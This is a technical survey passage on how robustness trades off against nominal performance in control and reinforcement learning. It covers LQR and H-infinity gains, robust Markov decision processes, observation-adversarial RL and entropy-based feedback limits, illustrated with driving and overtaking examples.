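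This happens because the nominal cost is flat at its minimum. A small shift in gain away from 0.618 changes the nominal cost only to second order but reduces the amplification in proportion to the shift. Further from the minimum, the nominal cost rises more steeply.

The more robust controller also performs better against the opponent it was designed for. When the opponent's average power is 0.76, the adversarial cost is 6.16 with the gain of 0.758 and 6.49 with the LQR gain.

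It also helps with some changes in the plant. Suppose the real car follows $x_{t+1} = (1+\delta_1)x_t + (1+\delta_2)u_t + w_t$ with constant errors $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$. The small-gain theorem guarantees that the loop stays stable if $\sqrt{\delta_1^2 + \delta_2^2}$ is below the inverse of the amplification. This bound is 0.53 for the LQR gain and 0.71 for a gain of 1.

Only gains between 0.618 and 1 involve a trade-off. A gain of 0.5 has a nominal cost of 1.667 and an amplification of 2.236, and raising it to 0.667 lowers both. A gain of 1.2 makes the car overshoot at every step and is worse than a gain of 1 on both measures.

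### Bounds on the nominal cost gap

For plants with many states there is usually no formula this simple. Lee and colleagues start from an exact expression for the nominal cost gap, the amount by which a stabilising gain $K$ exceeds the cost of the LQR gain $K_\star$:

$$\operatorname{Tr}\big(\Sigma(K)\,(K - K_\star)^\top (R + B^\top P_\star B)(K - K_\star)\big).$$

Here $\Sigma(K)$ is the long-run covariance of the state under $K$, and $P_\star$ is the LQR solution. The gap is roughly quadratic in the change in gain, which is roughly proportional to $M - P_\star$. Since $M - P_\star$ shrinks like $\gamma^{-2}$ as $\gamma$ grows, the gap shrinks like $\gamma^{-4}$.

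For a fixed plant with noise variance $\sigma_w^2$, the main terms of the bounds are

$$\text{lower bound} \sim \sigma_w^2\,\gamma^{-4}\,\eta^2, \qquad \text{upper bound} \sim \sigma_w^2\,\gamma^{-4}\,\nu^{-1}.$$

Both $\nu$ and $\eta$ come from controllability gramians, matrices that measure how strongly an input can move the state in each direction. $\nu$ is the smallest singular value of the gramian for the commands. If it is close to zero, the commands can barely move the state in some direction. $\eta$ is the largest singular value of the gramian for disturbances acting on the loop under the LQR controller, so it is large when disturbances can easily move that loop's state. Robustness therefore requires giving up little nominal performance if the commands can easily move the state in every direction, but a lot if disturbances strongly affect the nominal design.

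Controllability has a large effect in the one-state example. Suppose each command moves the car only half as far, so that $x_{t+1} = x_t + 0.5\,u_t + w_t$. At $\gamma^2 = 10$, the nominal cost gap rises from 0.007 to 0.17. Minimising the worst-case amplification raises the nominal cost by 95%, from 2.56 to 5.00, and lowers the amplification by 31%. For the original car, the corresponding figures are 24% and 26%. The modified car needs larger commands to cancel the same error, and the quadratic cost penalises them heavily.

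Both bounds require a sufficiently large penalty $\gamma^2$ on the opponent's power. In the original example, the condition for the upper bound holds at $\gamma^2 = 10$ but not at $\gamma^2 = 4$. The bounds therefore describe the range where robustness reduces nominal performance only a little, and don't cover the steep rise in the performance gap near the most robust controller. They also assume that the penalty is fixed. Lee and colleagues conjecture that the gap depends on the plant in a similar way when the opponent's power is fixed instead, and their simulations support this.

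The bounds show trends more reliably than they show the size of the gap. At $\gamma^2 = 10$, the lower bound for the one-state example is 0.0028, against a true gap of 0.0070. The upper bound can be much looser. When Lee and colleagues plotted both bounds for a related problem, estimating a single state from noisy measurements, the lower bound followed the true gap closely, but the upper bound exceeded it by several orders of magnitude. They attribute this excess to conservative estimates of how much the Riccati solution changes when the plant does.

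Observability plays the role in estimation that controllability plays in control. It measures how well the sensors reveal each direction of the state. The benchmark is the Kalman filter, which has the lowest average squared error among linear estimators when the model and noise levels are correct. The upper bound on the nominal performance lost by using a robust filter grows when observability is poor. The general lower bound becomes negative, and therefore uninformative, when the penalty on the adversary is high, but Lee and colleagues derive a more useful one for plants with a single state and sensor.

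### The double integrator and the pole

Lee and colleagues tested these trends on a plant with a position and a velocity. Each command changes the velocity, and at each step the position changes by $\rho$ times the velocity. A small $\rho$ makes the position hard to control. A small $\rho$ also makes the velocity hard to observe if the controller measures only the position. A path-following car has a similar structure, with heading error in place of velocity and speed times the time step in place of $\rho$.

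Controllers were designed for opponents of increasing power, up to 0.1, and each controller's nominal cost was plotted against its adversarial cost. As $\rho$ fell, the curves became wider, meaning that the most robust controller gave up more nominal performance. The same happened for estimation. The trade-off was more severe when the controller had to both estimate and control, because the two difficulties compounded. But a larger $\rho$ did not always lower the total cost, because beyond some point the plant also amplified disturbances more.

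Their second test was balancing a pole on a cart while a camera tracked a single point on the pole. The lower this point, the less its movement reveals about the pole's angle. On a linear model of the cart and pole, lowering the point made the trade-off more severe.

They then ran the controllers on the full nonlinear equations, with small random noise and no opponent. The robust controller had a much lower cost than the LQG controller at all three camera points tested. This is consistent with the theory, because the LQG controller is optimal for the linear model, which the simulated pole did not follow exactly. A robust controller can beat the nominal optimum in ordinary operation if the design model is slightly wrong.

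In *How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?*, Xu, Lee and colleagues (2021) studied the same task by fitting a linear model to data from camera images and designing an H-infinity controller for it. Lower camera points and noisier perception reduced the largest starting angle from which the controller could recover the pole. A few hundred data points gave the best performance this type of model allowed, so more data would not have removed the difficulty.

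The robust controller's performance loss also depends on the disturbance. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compares four controllers on a linear model of a Boeing 747. Under zero-mean random noise, the nominal controller performed best and the adversarially robust one did nearly as well. When the noise had a slowly varying mean, as a changing wind might, the adversarially robust controller beat the other three, including the pure H-infinity controller.

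*Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2026) gives a rough measure of the trade-off between nominal cost and robustness. It compares nominal and robust Riccati controllers on ten randomly generated plants per dimension, each under a grid of perturbed conditions. In two dimensions, one robustness setting lowered the worst cost by 0.080 on average and raised the nominal cost by 0.008. A milder setting lowered the worst cost by 0.033 without measurably raising the nominal cost. In five dimensions, the reported worst cost fell by 0.227 and the nominal cost rose by 0.090, a less favourable trade-off.

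### Mixed H2/H-infinity design

An engineer can also impose robustness as a constraint. Pai, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization of Mixed H2/H-infinity Control*, describe the standard version, which minimises the average (H2) cost while keeping the H-infinity norm below a chosen level. In the one-state example, limiting the amplification to 1.655 leads to the gain of 0.758 if the controller must be a single gain. The exact problem is hard to solve in general, so engineers usually minimise an upper bound on the H2 cost. *Policy Optimization for H2 Linear Control with H∞ Robustness Guarantee* (2019) explains that a memoryless gain is enough for this upper-bound design when the controller measures the full state. Pai and colleagues prove that in that case every point where the gradient vanishes is a global optimum, so gradient-based training cannot settle at a merely local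 one. For the exact problem, *Optimal Infinite-Horizon Mixed H2/H∞ Control* (2024) cites a proof by Megretski that the optimal controller has infinite order whenever the constraint matters, meaning that no finite internal state can implement it. Memory can therefore improve this trade-off even when the plant is linear and fully known.

### When the noise differs from the training data

A more specific risk for a driving policy that relies on a camera is that the camera's errors may be larger in rain than in training. Before Lee and colleagues quantified a related trade-off, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019) proved in *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control* that a trade-off exists in this setting. They consider a constant-gain filter that estimates the state of a known, stable linear plant from noisy measurements. Its nominal error is the mean squared error at the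 expected noise level, and its sensitivity is the rate at which this error grows with the variance of the sensor noise. They show that the lowest achievable sensitivity falls strictly as the permitted nominal error rises. The Kalman filter is at one end of this curve, with the lowest error and the highest sensitivity. A filter with zero gain is at the other end, with zero sensitivity because it ignores the sensor.

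Take a plant $x_{t+1} = 0.9x_t + w_t$ with a sensor that measures $x$, where both noises have variance 1. The Kalman filter has a gain of 0.597 and an error of 0.60. If rain raises the variance of the sensor noise to 4 and the gain stays the same, the error grows to 1.83. A filter with a gain of 0.4 has an error of 0.73 in clear weather and 1.41 in rain. But a filter that detected the rain and switched to the best gain would have errors of 0.60 and 1.39, which are lower in both conditions. The theorem does not rule this out, since it covers only constant gains. It also assumes that only the sensor noise changes, not the plant. The main proof assumes a stable plant, although the authors explain how to extend it to most unstable ones.

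Al Makdah and colleagues then simulated a simple vehicle that followed a path using camera measurements of its position. The controller tracked the path better with a Kalman filter when the noise was near the expected level, and better with a robust filter when the noise was much larger. They also took camera errors in clear and rainy weather from the driving simulator CARLA. The proof assumes Gaussian errors, and these were not Gaussian, but the most accurate of six filters was still the most sensitive. The theorem covers only estimation, so the trade-off in the vehicle's closed-loop driving performance is shown only numerically.

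An engineer may also have too few samples to know the noise distribution. *The Price of Distributional Robustness in Linear Quadratic Control* (Martin and Belgioioso, 2026) analyses a controller designed for the worst distribution within a chosen distance of the observed data. It compares this controller with an ideal linear controller designed with knowledge of the true distribution. The paper shows that the excess cost grows at most linearly with the chosen distance when that distance is small, and at most quadratically when it is larger.

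The number of samples that guarantees an excess cost within a tolerance $\epsilon$ scales as $1/\epsilon^d$, where $d$ counts every noise value over the control horizon. With one state, one sensor and ten time steps, $d$ is 20, so halving the tolerance multiplies this number by about a million. The controller may well need far fewer samples in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

### What a driving policy lacks

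The bounds of Lee and colleagues require a known linear plant, a quadratic cost and exact optimisation, and the control bounds also require access to the full state. A car is close enough to linear for these results to be a useful guide when its speed is nearly constant and its steering angles are small. This no longer holds in a skid, because tyre force stops growing in proportion to the slip angle. A reinforcement-learning algorithm also usually lacks an exact model of the car and has to improve the policy from sampled drives.

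The quadratic cost matters because it lets a policy gain a little robustness with almost no loss of nominal performance. But many driving rewards include a large penalty for a collision or for leaving the track, and in racing, the fastest line in a perfectly predictable car often runs along the edge of the track. The best policy is then at a constraint, not at a smooth minimum where small changes have little effect, so even the first centimetre of safety margin adds lap time. A small amount of robustness might therefore reduce a racing policy's nominal performance proportionally more than the $\gamma^{-4}$ result suggests. Gentle lane keeping, where the penalty grows gradually with the error, is closer to the quadratic case.

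Exact optimisation is the requirement that trained policies most clearly fail to meet. The nominal cost gap measures the distance from the true optimum, which is unknown for a neural driving policy. Imperfect training can hide the trade-off, as in the example of the dry and wet roads, or exaggerate it. If adversarial training overshoots to the equivalent of a gain of 1.2, the nominal cost rises by far more than robustness requires.

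## Results for Markov decision processes, the setting of reinforcement learning

A Markov decision process can have any transition probabilities, and its reward can include a sudden penalty for a crash. It does not require the linear plant or quadratic cost of the previous section. Theorems about these processes are therefore closer to the problem a driving policy is trained to solve, although most of them describe optimal policies rather than trained ones.

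### The robust Markov decision process

An ordinary Markov decision process has one set of transition probabilities $P$. A robust one has a whole set $\mathcal U$ of possible $P$, and the designer looks for the policy with the highest guaranteed return:

$$\max_\pi \min_{P \in \mathcal U} \ \mathbb E_{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \beta^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Here $r$ is the reward and $\beta$, slightly below 1, discounts later rewards. The result is the max-min value. Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) developed the theory that later work builds on.

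Suppose a car is behind a slow truck. Following the truck gives a return of +3. Overtaking gives +10 if it succeeds, which happens with probability $p$, and −100 if it fails, so its expected return is $110p - 100$. At the nominal value $p = 0.95$, this is 4.5, so overtaking is better than following.

| Lowest $p$ in the set | Worst-case return of overtaking | Worst-case return of following | Robust choice | Nominal return given up |
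|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | 3.4 | 3 | overtake | 0 |
| 0.90 | −1 | 3 | follow | 1.5 |

If $p$ can fall only to 0.94, overtaking is optimal for both objectives, so robustness causes no nominal loss. The robust choice changes at about 0.936, where the nominal loss jumps from 0 to 1.5 because the car must either overtake or not. In the linear-quadratic examples, the nominal loss rose smoothly from zero as the controller became more robust, because the steering gain could change by small amounts.

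The set in this example can also be too large. If $p$ never falls below 0.94 but the designer allows for values as low as 0.90, the car gives up 1.5 at every truck for protection it does not need.

### Rectangularity

Solving the max-min problem is easy only for some sets. The usual assumption is rectangularity, which means that the opponent can choose the transition probabilities for each state and action separately, without regard to its choices elsewhere. The robust value then satisfies

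$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[ r(s,a) + \beta \min_{p \in \mathcal P(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,V(s') \Big],$$

where $\mathcal P(s,a)$ is the set of possible distributions over the next state. Starting from any guess for $V$ and applying the right-hand side repeatedly shrinks the error by at least a factor $\beta$ each time. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, summarise the main consequence: a policy that uses only the current state achieves the best guaranteed return, even when the alternatives include policies that use the whole history. A policy with memory has no advantage here, because what the opponent did earlier does not restrict what it does next.

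In practice, the uncertain probabilities in different states are often linked. Suppose the car meets one truck on the way out and another on the way back, and the returns add up. Wind makes overtaking harder in one direction and easier in the other, so $p$ is 0.90 on one leg and 0.98 on the other, or 0.95 on both when the air is calm. Overtaking twice then returns at least 6.8, compared with 6 for following twice. A rectangular set that contains these cases must also contain a headwind on both legs, where $p$ is 0.90 each time and overtaking twice returns −2. The robust policy for that set therefore follows both trucks, which returns 3 less than overtaking on a calm day and 0.8 less on a windy one.

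Designers accept this because the problem can be NP-hard without rectangularity, as Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021) explain in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*. An alternative is to search approximately. In *Approximate Robust Control of Uncertain Dynamical Systems*, Leurent, Blanco and colleagues (2019) planned a simulated car's path through a roundabout without knowing which exits the other cars would take. The set was not rectangular, because a driver's route stays the same throughout a manoeuvre. Their planner simulated whole sequences of actions under every possible combination of routes and took the minimum only at the end.

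Over 100 episodes, the robust planner had a mean return of 10.78 and a worst return of 8.99. A planner that knew the other cars' behaviour had a mean of 10.84 and a worst return of 9.83. The difference in means is probably within sampling error, so robustness had little effect on mean return here. The paper's "nominal" planner had a mean of 8.85, but it assumed a model drawn at random from the set, so the robust planner's higher mean is not evidence that robustness improved nominal performance.

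### How large the nominal loss can be

A short argument limits the loss for any set. Write $G(\pi, P)$ for the return of policy $\pi$ under $P$, with $\pi_N$, $\pi_R$ and $P_0$ as before. The robust policy's nominal return is at least its worst-case return, which is at least the nominal policy's worst-case return. Therefore

$$G(\pi_N,P_0) - G(\pi_R,P_0) \ \le\ G(\pi_N,P_0) - \min_{P\in\mathcal U} G(\pi_N,P).$$

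An optimal robust policy never gives up more nominal return than the nominal policy would lose in its worst case. In the overtaking example, when $p$ can be as low as 0.90, the robust policy gives up 1.5 and the nominal policy would lose 5.5.

Kim and Sreenath measure the size of the set by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. They show that if each next-state distribution may be at most $\epsilon$ from the nominal one, the gap between a policy's nominal and worst-case returns grows at most like $\sqrt\epsilon$. By the inequality above, the nominal loss also grows at most like $\sqrt\epsilon$.

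The constant makes this guarantee weak for long tasks. With rewards between 0 and 1, a standard calculation shows that the gap is at most $\beta\sqrt{\epsilon/2}/(1-\beta)^2$. At $\beta = 0.99$, the largest possible return is 100, and the bound drops below 10 only when $\epsilon$ is under about 0.000002. Even a drop in a success probability from 0.95 to 0.94 requires an $\epsilon$ of 0.001.

Experiments are needed to measure how much performance trained policies lose in practice. Kim and Sreenath trained simulated quadrotors to carry a payload on a cable along a set path, then tested them with a payload twice as heavy as the heaviest in the training range, a cable twice as long as the longest, and stronger disturbances. Their method, RAPO, biases the simulation towards bad outcomes within a divergence limit and more often samples the versions of the plant on which the current policy does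 worst.

| Training method | Tracking error, familiar conditions | Tracking error, changed conditions | Crashes, changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, a standard algorithm | 7.5 cm | 18.2 cm | 40% |
| PPO with domain randomization | 7.8 cm | 14.6 cm | 12% |
| EPOpt, which emphasises the worst cases | 9.1 cm | 13.9 cm | 16% |
| RARL, a form of adversarial training | 8.4 cm | 15.2 cm | 25% |
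| RAPO | 7.6 cm | 9.4 cm | 0% |

All four robust methods have slightly larger errors than PPO in familiar conditions, which fits the observed pattern. But RAPO's error is only 1 mm larger than PPO's, and RAPO is also the most robust, so robustness does not require most of the accuracy loss seen with EPOpt and RARL. The tracking errors include only flights that did not crash, which biases the comparison in PPO's favor. The crash rates come from 20 flights per method.

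### When the observations are wrong

The results so far assume that the policy observes the true state and that the plant is uncertain. A camera or GPS receiver can also report the wrong state. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) models this as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. In each state $s$, an adversary picks an observation from a permitted set $B(s)$ of nearby states. The policy chooses its action from that observation, but the car's next state depends on the action and the true state.

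The example has three states and two actions. In each state, one action is correct and earns a reward of 1. With $\beta = 0.99$, the nominally optimal policy earns 100. The adversary can disguise any state as any other, so it can make this policy choose the wrong action every time and reduce its return to 0. A policy that picks actions at random earns 50 with or without the adversary, because its choices don't depend on what it observes. Only the nominally optimal policy earns 100 without the adversary, so the trade-off at the optimum is strict.

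Unlike in ordinary decision processes, a random policy can also be better than every deterministic one, and there may be no policy that is best from every starting state. In the example, always choosing the first action under attack earns 100 when starting from two of the states and 0 when starting from the third. Zhang and colleagues therefore say that an optimal policy need not exist. But if the designer fixes how often the car starts in each state, some policy has the best worst-case average.

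They also prove that a policy loses little reward under attack if its action probabilities barely change when a state is replaced by any false observation the attacker is allowed to substitute. This bound is loose too. With rewards of size at most 1 and $\beta = 0.99$, it is informative only if those probabilities change by less than about half a percentage point. Its main use is to suggest training the policy with a penalty for reacting differently to similar observations. In several environments, policies trained this way did better even without an attack.

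Both results assume that the policy acts only on the latest observation. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang and Chen, 2021) found that past states and actions can help.

### The claim that the nominal optimum is already robust

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, argue that robustness to wrong observations need not cost any nominal performance. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the best return achievable after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Their consistency assumption is

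$$\arg\max_a Q^*(s',a) = \arg\max_a Q^*(s,a) \quad\text{for every state } s \text{ and every } s' \text{ with } \|s'-s\| \le \epsilon.$$

This condition means that every observation the adversary may substitute has the same best action as the true state. A nominally optimal policy that sees $s'$ therefore takes an action that is also optimal in $s$, so the attack does not lower its return. No policy can achieve a higher return under attack than the nominal optimum does without one, so the nominally optimal policy is also optimal under attack.

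The assumption is much stronger than it looks. Suppose a car can steer left or right and its lateral error can take any value between −1 m and 1 m. If the adversary can shift the observed position by 5 cm, the assumption requires the same best action at −1 m and −0.95 m, at −0.95 m and −0.90 m, and so on up to 1 m, so the car would have to steer in the same direction everywhere. In general, the assumption can hold for all states only if gaps wider than $\epsilon$ separate the states that need different actions.

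Li and colleagues acknowledge that some states violate it, but argue that they are rare. They prove that every such state lies within $\epsilon$ of one where two actions are equally good or where $Q^*$ jumps. They estimate the volume of these states at around $\epsilon^d$ in a $d$-dimensional state space, which is tiny for camera images. This estimate fits isolated points, but the boundary between "steer left" and "steer right" is normally a surface, and the volume near a surface shrinks only in proportion to $\epsilon$. A car that keeps its lane well also spends much of its time close to that boundary.

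A better defence of their conclusion is that when actions have nearly equal values, choosing the wrong one reduces the return very little. If $Q^*$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, a policy that picks the best action for the wrong observation loses at most $2L\epsilon$ per step, and at most $2L\epsilon/(1-\beta)$ in total. The nominal optimum is therefore approximately robust wherever nearby states have similar values, even when the assumption fails. Serious failures occur where a small difference in the observation makes a large difference to the return.

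### Two nearly identical camera images

Driving has such jumps. For example, two images of a road at dusk may be identical except that one contains a pedestrian in dark clothes, whose outline differs from the background by one grey level out of 255. The reward for continuing is +3 on the empty road and −100 if the pedestrian is there. The reward for braking is +1 in both cases. We assume that 5% of such scenes contain a pedestrian and that the adversary can change each pixel by one grey level, so it can make either image identical to the other.

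| Policy | Return without attack | Return under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Continue if the road looks empty, otherwise brake | 2.90 | −4.05 |
| Always brake | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The assumption fails because the two images require different actions, and the trade-off is strict. The best policy under attack always brakes and loses 1.9 in nominal return. A better training algorithm cannot remove this loss, because the attacked image does not contain the information the policy needs, but a second sensor might provide it.

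In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025), Li, Zhang and colleagues replace the assumption with a restriction on the adversary, which may substitute only observations that have the same best action as the true one. They say this model applies wherever the original one does. In the pedestrian example, the restriction would rule out the dangerous attack, but glare and sensor noise are not restricted in this way. The theory also assumes a finite set of actions. If the steering angle is continuous and the best angle changes steadily with the car's position, almost any error in the observed position changes the best action, though usually only a little.

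### Why trained networks fail anyway

The more useful part of the 2024 paper may be its explanation of why networks are fragile. Reinforcement learning usually reduces the average error in the estimate of $Q^*$. Li and colleagues construct a task in which an estimate can have a tiny average error and choose the right action almost everywhere, yet have a mistake within $\epsilon$ of every state, so the adversary can always reach one. The mistakes form many narrow spikes that add almost nothing to the average error. A small maximum error rules out such spikes in that task, so Li and colleagues train a network called CAR-DQN to minimize an approximation of the maximum error.

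They tested it on four Atari games, with attacks that changed each pixel by at most one grey level. In RoadRunner the scores were:

| Network | Score without attack | Score under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 41,492 | 0 |
| SA-DQN, trained with the penalty of Zhang and colleagues | 33,380 | 20,482 |
| CAR-DQN | 49,700 | 43,286 |

The first two networks show a typical trade-off, but CAR-DQN outscores each of them both with and without the attack. SA-DQN's lower nominal score therefore reflects its training method and not a limit of the game. Part of CAR-DQN's nominal gain may come from extra training, since it started from a trained network and continued for 4.5 million steps. The attack used ten gradient steps, and a stronger one might lower the scores further.

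Atari also suits the consistency assumption. Moving an object on the screen usually changes some pixels by far more than one grey level, so frames that require different actions tend to be well separated, unlike camera images of a foggy road.

### Robustness as a penalty

Zhang and colleagues improve robustness by adding a penalty to the training objective, a technique called regularisation. Derman and colleagues prove that for some kinds of uncertainty a penalty and a worst case are exactly the same thing. The simplest case has uncertain rewards. Let $\pi_s$ be the vector of action probabilities in state $s$, and let the opponent change the vector of rewards in that state by any $\delta$ of length at most $\alpha$. The worst expected reward is

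$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\alpha} \sum_a \pi_s(a)\big(r(s,a)+\delta(a)\big) = \sum_a \pi_s(a)\,r(s,a) - \alpha\|\pi_s\|,$$

because the most harmful $\delta$ points directly against $\pi_s$. The designer can forget about the opponent and subtract $\alpha\|\pi_s\|$ from the reward instead. A policy that always takes the same action has $\|\pi_s\| = 1$, and one that splits evenly between two actions has about 0.71, so the penalty favours mixing.

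With nominal returns of 4.5 for overtaking and 3 for following, the penalty does not change the best policy when $\alpha$ is at most 1.5. At $\alpha = 3$, the best policy overtakes 69% of the time, which lowers the nominal return by 0.47 and raises the worst-case return from 1.50 to 1.77. Regularisation, like robustness, can therefore lower the nominal return or leave it unchanged.

Many algorithms already reward randomness in the policy through an entropy term. Derman and colleagues show that this term also corresponds to a set of uncertain rewards, which depends on the policy. This set does not cover a wet road, because a wet road changes the transitions. For uncertain transitions they derive a second penalty, $\alpha_P\,\beta\,\|V\|\,\|\pi_s\|$, where $\alpha_P$ is the permitted change in the transition probabilities and $V$ is the vector of values of all states. Because the penalty contains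 the values that the algorithm computes, their convergence proof requires a small $\alpha_P$. With 10,000 states and $\beta = 0.99$, $\alpha_P$ has to be below about 0.0001.

The equivalence saves computation. On a grid of 25 squares, evaluating one policy took 54.8 seconds with an explicit worst-case search and 0.02 seconds with the penalty. Both calculations gave the same value, so the faster method does not change how much return a robust policy gives up.

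### A cost in return and a cost in training data

A robust policy loses some nominal return on every trip, while its training data only has to be collected once. The amount of data needed can fall as the loss in return grows, and vice versa.

Suppose the designer doesn't know that $p$ is 0.95 and estimates it from recorded attempts to overtake. Overtaking is the better choice if $p$ is above 0.936, and it takes about 1,000 attempts to place the estimate two standard errors above that threshold. A robust designer who allows for a drop of 0.01 in $p$ must show that $p - 0.01$ is above the threshold, which takes about 14,000 attempts. This designer still chooses to overtake and so loses no nominal return, but needs 14 times as much data. If the designer allows for a drop of 0.05, about 140 attempts are enough to show that following is the robust choice. That decision takes less data than the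 nominal one but lowers the nominal return by 1.5.

Shi and colleagues (2023) prove a general version of this for processes with finitely many states and actions, where the designer can sample the nominal model at any state and action. If total variation distance, the largest change in the probability of any event, defines the uncertainty set, learning a robust policy on the hardest problems requires no more samples than learning an ordinary one. It can require far more if the chi-squared divergence defines the set.

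## Which limits survive when the controller is nonlinear or has memory

A neural driving policy is not a linear controller with fixed settings, so limits proved for linear loops do not automatically apply to it. Some of these limits do not depend on linearity and restrict a neural policy as much as any other controller. Others hold only because a linear controller with fixed settings cannot identify the plant it is controlling.

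### Sensor errors and real displacements

The identity $S + T = 1$ applies only to linear loops, but the conflict behind it also limits controllers that are nonlinear or have memory. Suppose a policy measures the car's sideways position with a single camera. Whether a gust would otherwise push the car 10 cm to the left or the camera's estimate drifts by 10 cm in the same direction, the policy receives the same measurements and sends the same steering commands. A policy that corrects for the gust must therefore also steer the car off course in response to the camera error, regardless of its architecture or memory.

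A linear controller can separate camera error from real movement only by frequency, but a nonlinear policy can also use other differences. If the estimated lateral position jumps by 30 cm between two frames, the jump is almost certainly a camera error, because a car cannot move sideways that fast. The policy can ignore the jump and still respond to small changes. When an error looks just like real movement, the policy needs a second sensor to tell them apart.

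### Entropy bounds in place of the Bode integral

The proof of the Bode integral requires $S$ to be a function of a complex variable, and a nonlinear loop has no such function. Zang and Iglesias (2003) extend the integral to nonlinear systems by using entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a signal is. *Fundamental Limitations of Disturbance Attenuation in the Presence of Side Information* (Martins, Dahleh and Doyle, 2007) proves a version for a linear plant with almost any controller, including one that is nonlinear and changes over time, provided it is causal, meaning its commands cannot depend on the future.

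Let $u_t$ be the command and $d_t$ a random disturbance added to it, so that $e_t = u_t + d_t$ enters the plant. The plant takes at least one step to respond, so $u_t$ can depend only on earlier disturbances, the starting state and any sensor noise. Once these are known, $u_t$ is a known number, and adding it to $d_t$ does not make the sum more predictable than $d_t$. Therefore $e_t$ is at least as hard to predict from its past as $d_t$ is from its own past.

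An unstable plant adds a second term. To stabilise it, the loop has to carry information about the starting state, at a rate of at least $\log_2|\lambda|$ bits per step for each unstable eigenvalue $\lambda$. If $e_t$ settles into a steady statistical pattern and the disturbance is Gaussian, the result is

$$\frac{1}{2\pi}\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \log_2 \hat S(\omega)\, d\omega \ \ge\ \sum_i \max\{0, \log_2|\lambda_i|\},$$

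where $\hat S(\omega)$ is the square root of the ratio between the power of $e$ and the power of $d$ at frequency $\omega$, measured in radians per step. For a linear controller, $\hat S$ is the ordinary $|S|$.

The theorem also assumes that the average squared state stays bounded and that the controller does not know the starting state exactly. When the signals are not stationary, the frequency version no longer applies, but the inequality between the entropies still holds. In *Feedback Control in the Presence of Noisy Channels*, Martins and Dahleh (2008) describe this inequality as a conservation law, under which causal feedback cannot reduce the total randomness that disturbances bring into the loop, only move it to other times or frequencies. Fang, Chen and Ishii derive Bode-type integrals for any causal controller that stabilises the plant in *Fundamental Limitations of Feedback and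 Networked Feedback Systems*.

A neural policy is therefore still subject to the waterbed effect, even though it is nonlinear. Suppose it cuts errors tenfold at frequencies up to 2 rad/s and has no effect above 5 rad/s. If it amplifies errors evenly between those frequencies, it must do so by a factor of at least 4.6, as a linear controller would. The theorem does not set the 5 rad/s limit. At 20 commands per second, a policy could in principle act at frequencies up to 63 rad/s, and if it could use them all, a factor of 1.08 would be enough. Most of the amplification therefore results from the hardware's limited bandwidth, which limits neural and linear controllers alike.

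Unlike $S$, the nonlinear curve $\hat S$ can depend on the disturbance, so a policy may have one curve for light gusts and another for strong ones. $\hat S$ also describes $e$, the signal entering the plant, rather than the car's lateral error. In a linear loop with one input and one output, the same $S$ describes both signals, but in a nonlinear loop they can behave differently.

*Fundamental Limits of Controlled Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (Fang and Zhu, 2020) turns the entropy argument into bounds on the size of signals, and explicitly includes controllers trained by reinforcement learning. For a Gaussian disturbance, the root-mean-square size of $e$ is at least that of the unpredictable part of $d$, multiplied by the size of every unstable eigenvalue. If the plant is stable and each gust equals 90% of the previous one plus a new random part of size 1, the gusts have a root-mean-square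 size of 2.29. A controller that predicts them well can reduce $e$ to 1, but no controller can get below that. If the gusts are independent from step to step, no controller can reduce $e$ at all.

Fang and Zhu derive a similar bound for the plant's output. It depends on the zeros that make a plant initially respond in the wrong direction, instead of on the unstable eigenvalues. They also bound other measures of size, such as the average fourth power of $e$, and conclude that the optimal controller for these measures must be nonlinear when the disturbance is Gaussian. This conclusion follows only if some controller attains the bound. With independent Gaussian gusts and a stable plant, no controller attains it, and the best policy is to send no command, which is a linear policy.

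One bound holds even when the plant is nonlinear, as a skidding car is. It has no term for instability, so it limits only feedback's ability to cancel unpredictable disturbances. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Continuous-Time Control and Filtering Limitations* (2022) derives an instability term for nonlinear plants in continuous time, but notes that its connection to the Bode integral is less explicit than for linear plants.

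The assumptions can also fail for an unstable car. Steering has a maximum angle, so a large enough gust can push the car beyond recovery. If gusts can be arbitrarily large, as Gaussian ones can, no policy keeps the average squared state bounded.

### Seeing a bend before it arrives

A camera often shows a bend before the car reaches it. Martins and colleagues model this by giving the controller a preview of the disturbance through a channel that carries at most $C$ bits per step. The right-hand side of their inequality then falls by $C$. With a stable plant and one bit per step, the average of $\log_2\hat S$ can be as low as $-1$, so a controller could halve the disturbance at every frequency. They construct a controller that attains the bound when the channel has Gaussian noise and a stable linear controller can stabilise the plant.

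The waterbed effect therefore applies fully to a sudden gust but only partly to curvature that a camera or map reveals in advance. The bound does not account for how far ahead the preview reaches, so it may be too optimistic for a camera that detects the bend late.

In *Fundamental Limitations of Performance in the Presence of Finite Capacity Feedback*, Martins and Dahleh consider a controller that receives measurements through a channel of limited capacity. Stabilising the plant uses part of that capacity, leaving only the rest for reducing disturbances. A network that compresses each camera image too heavily before choosing a steering angle could face the same limit.

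### Worst-case disturbances on a known plant

H-infinity control minimizes worst-case amplification. Khargonekar and Poolla proved in 1986 that when the plant is linear and known, nonlinear, time-varying controllers cannot achieve a lower worst-case amplification than the best linear controller.

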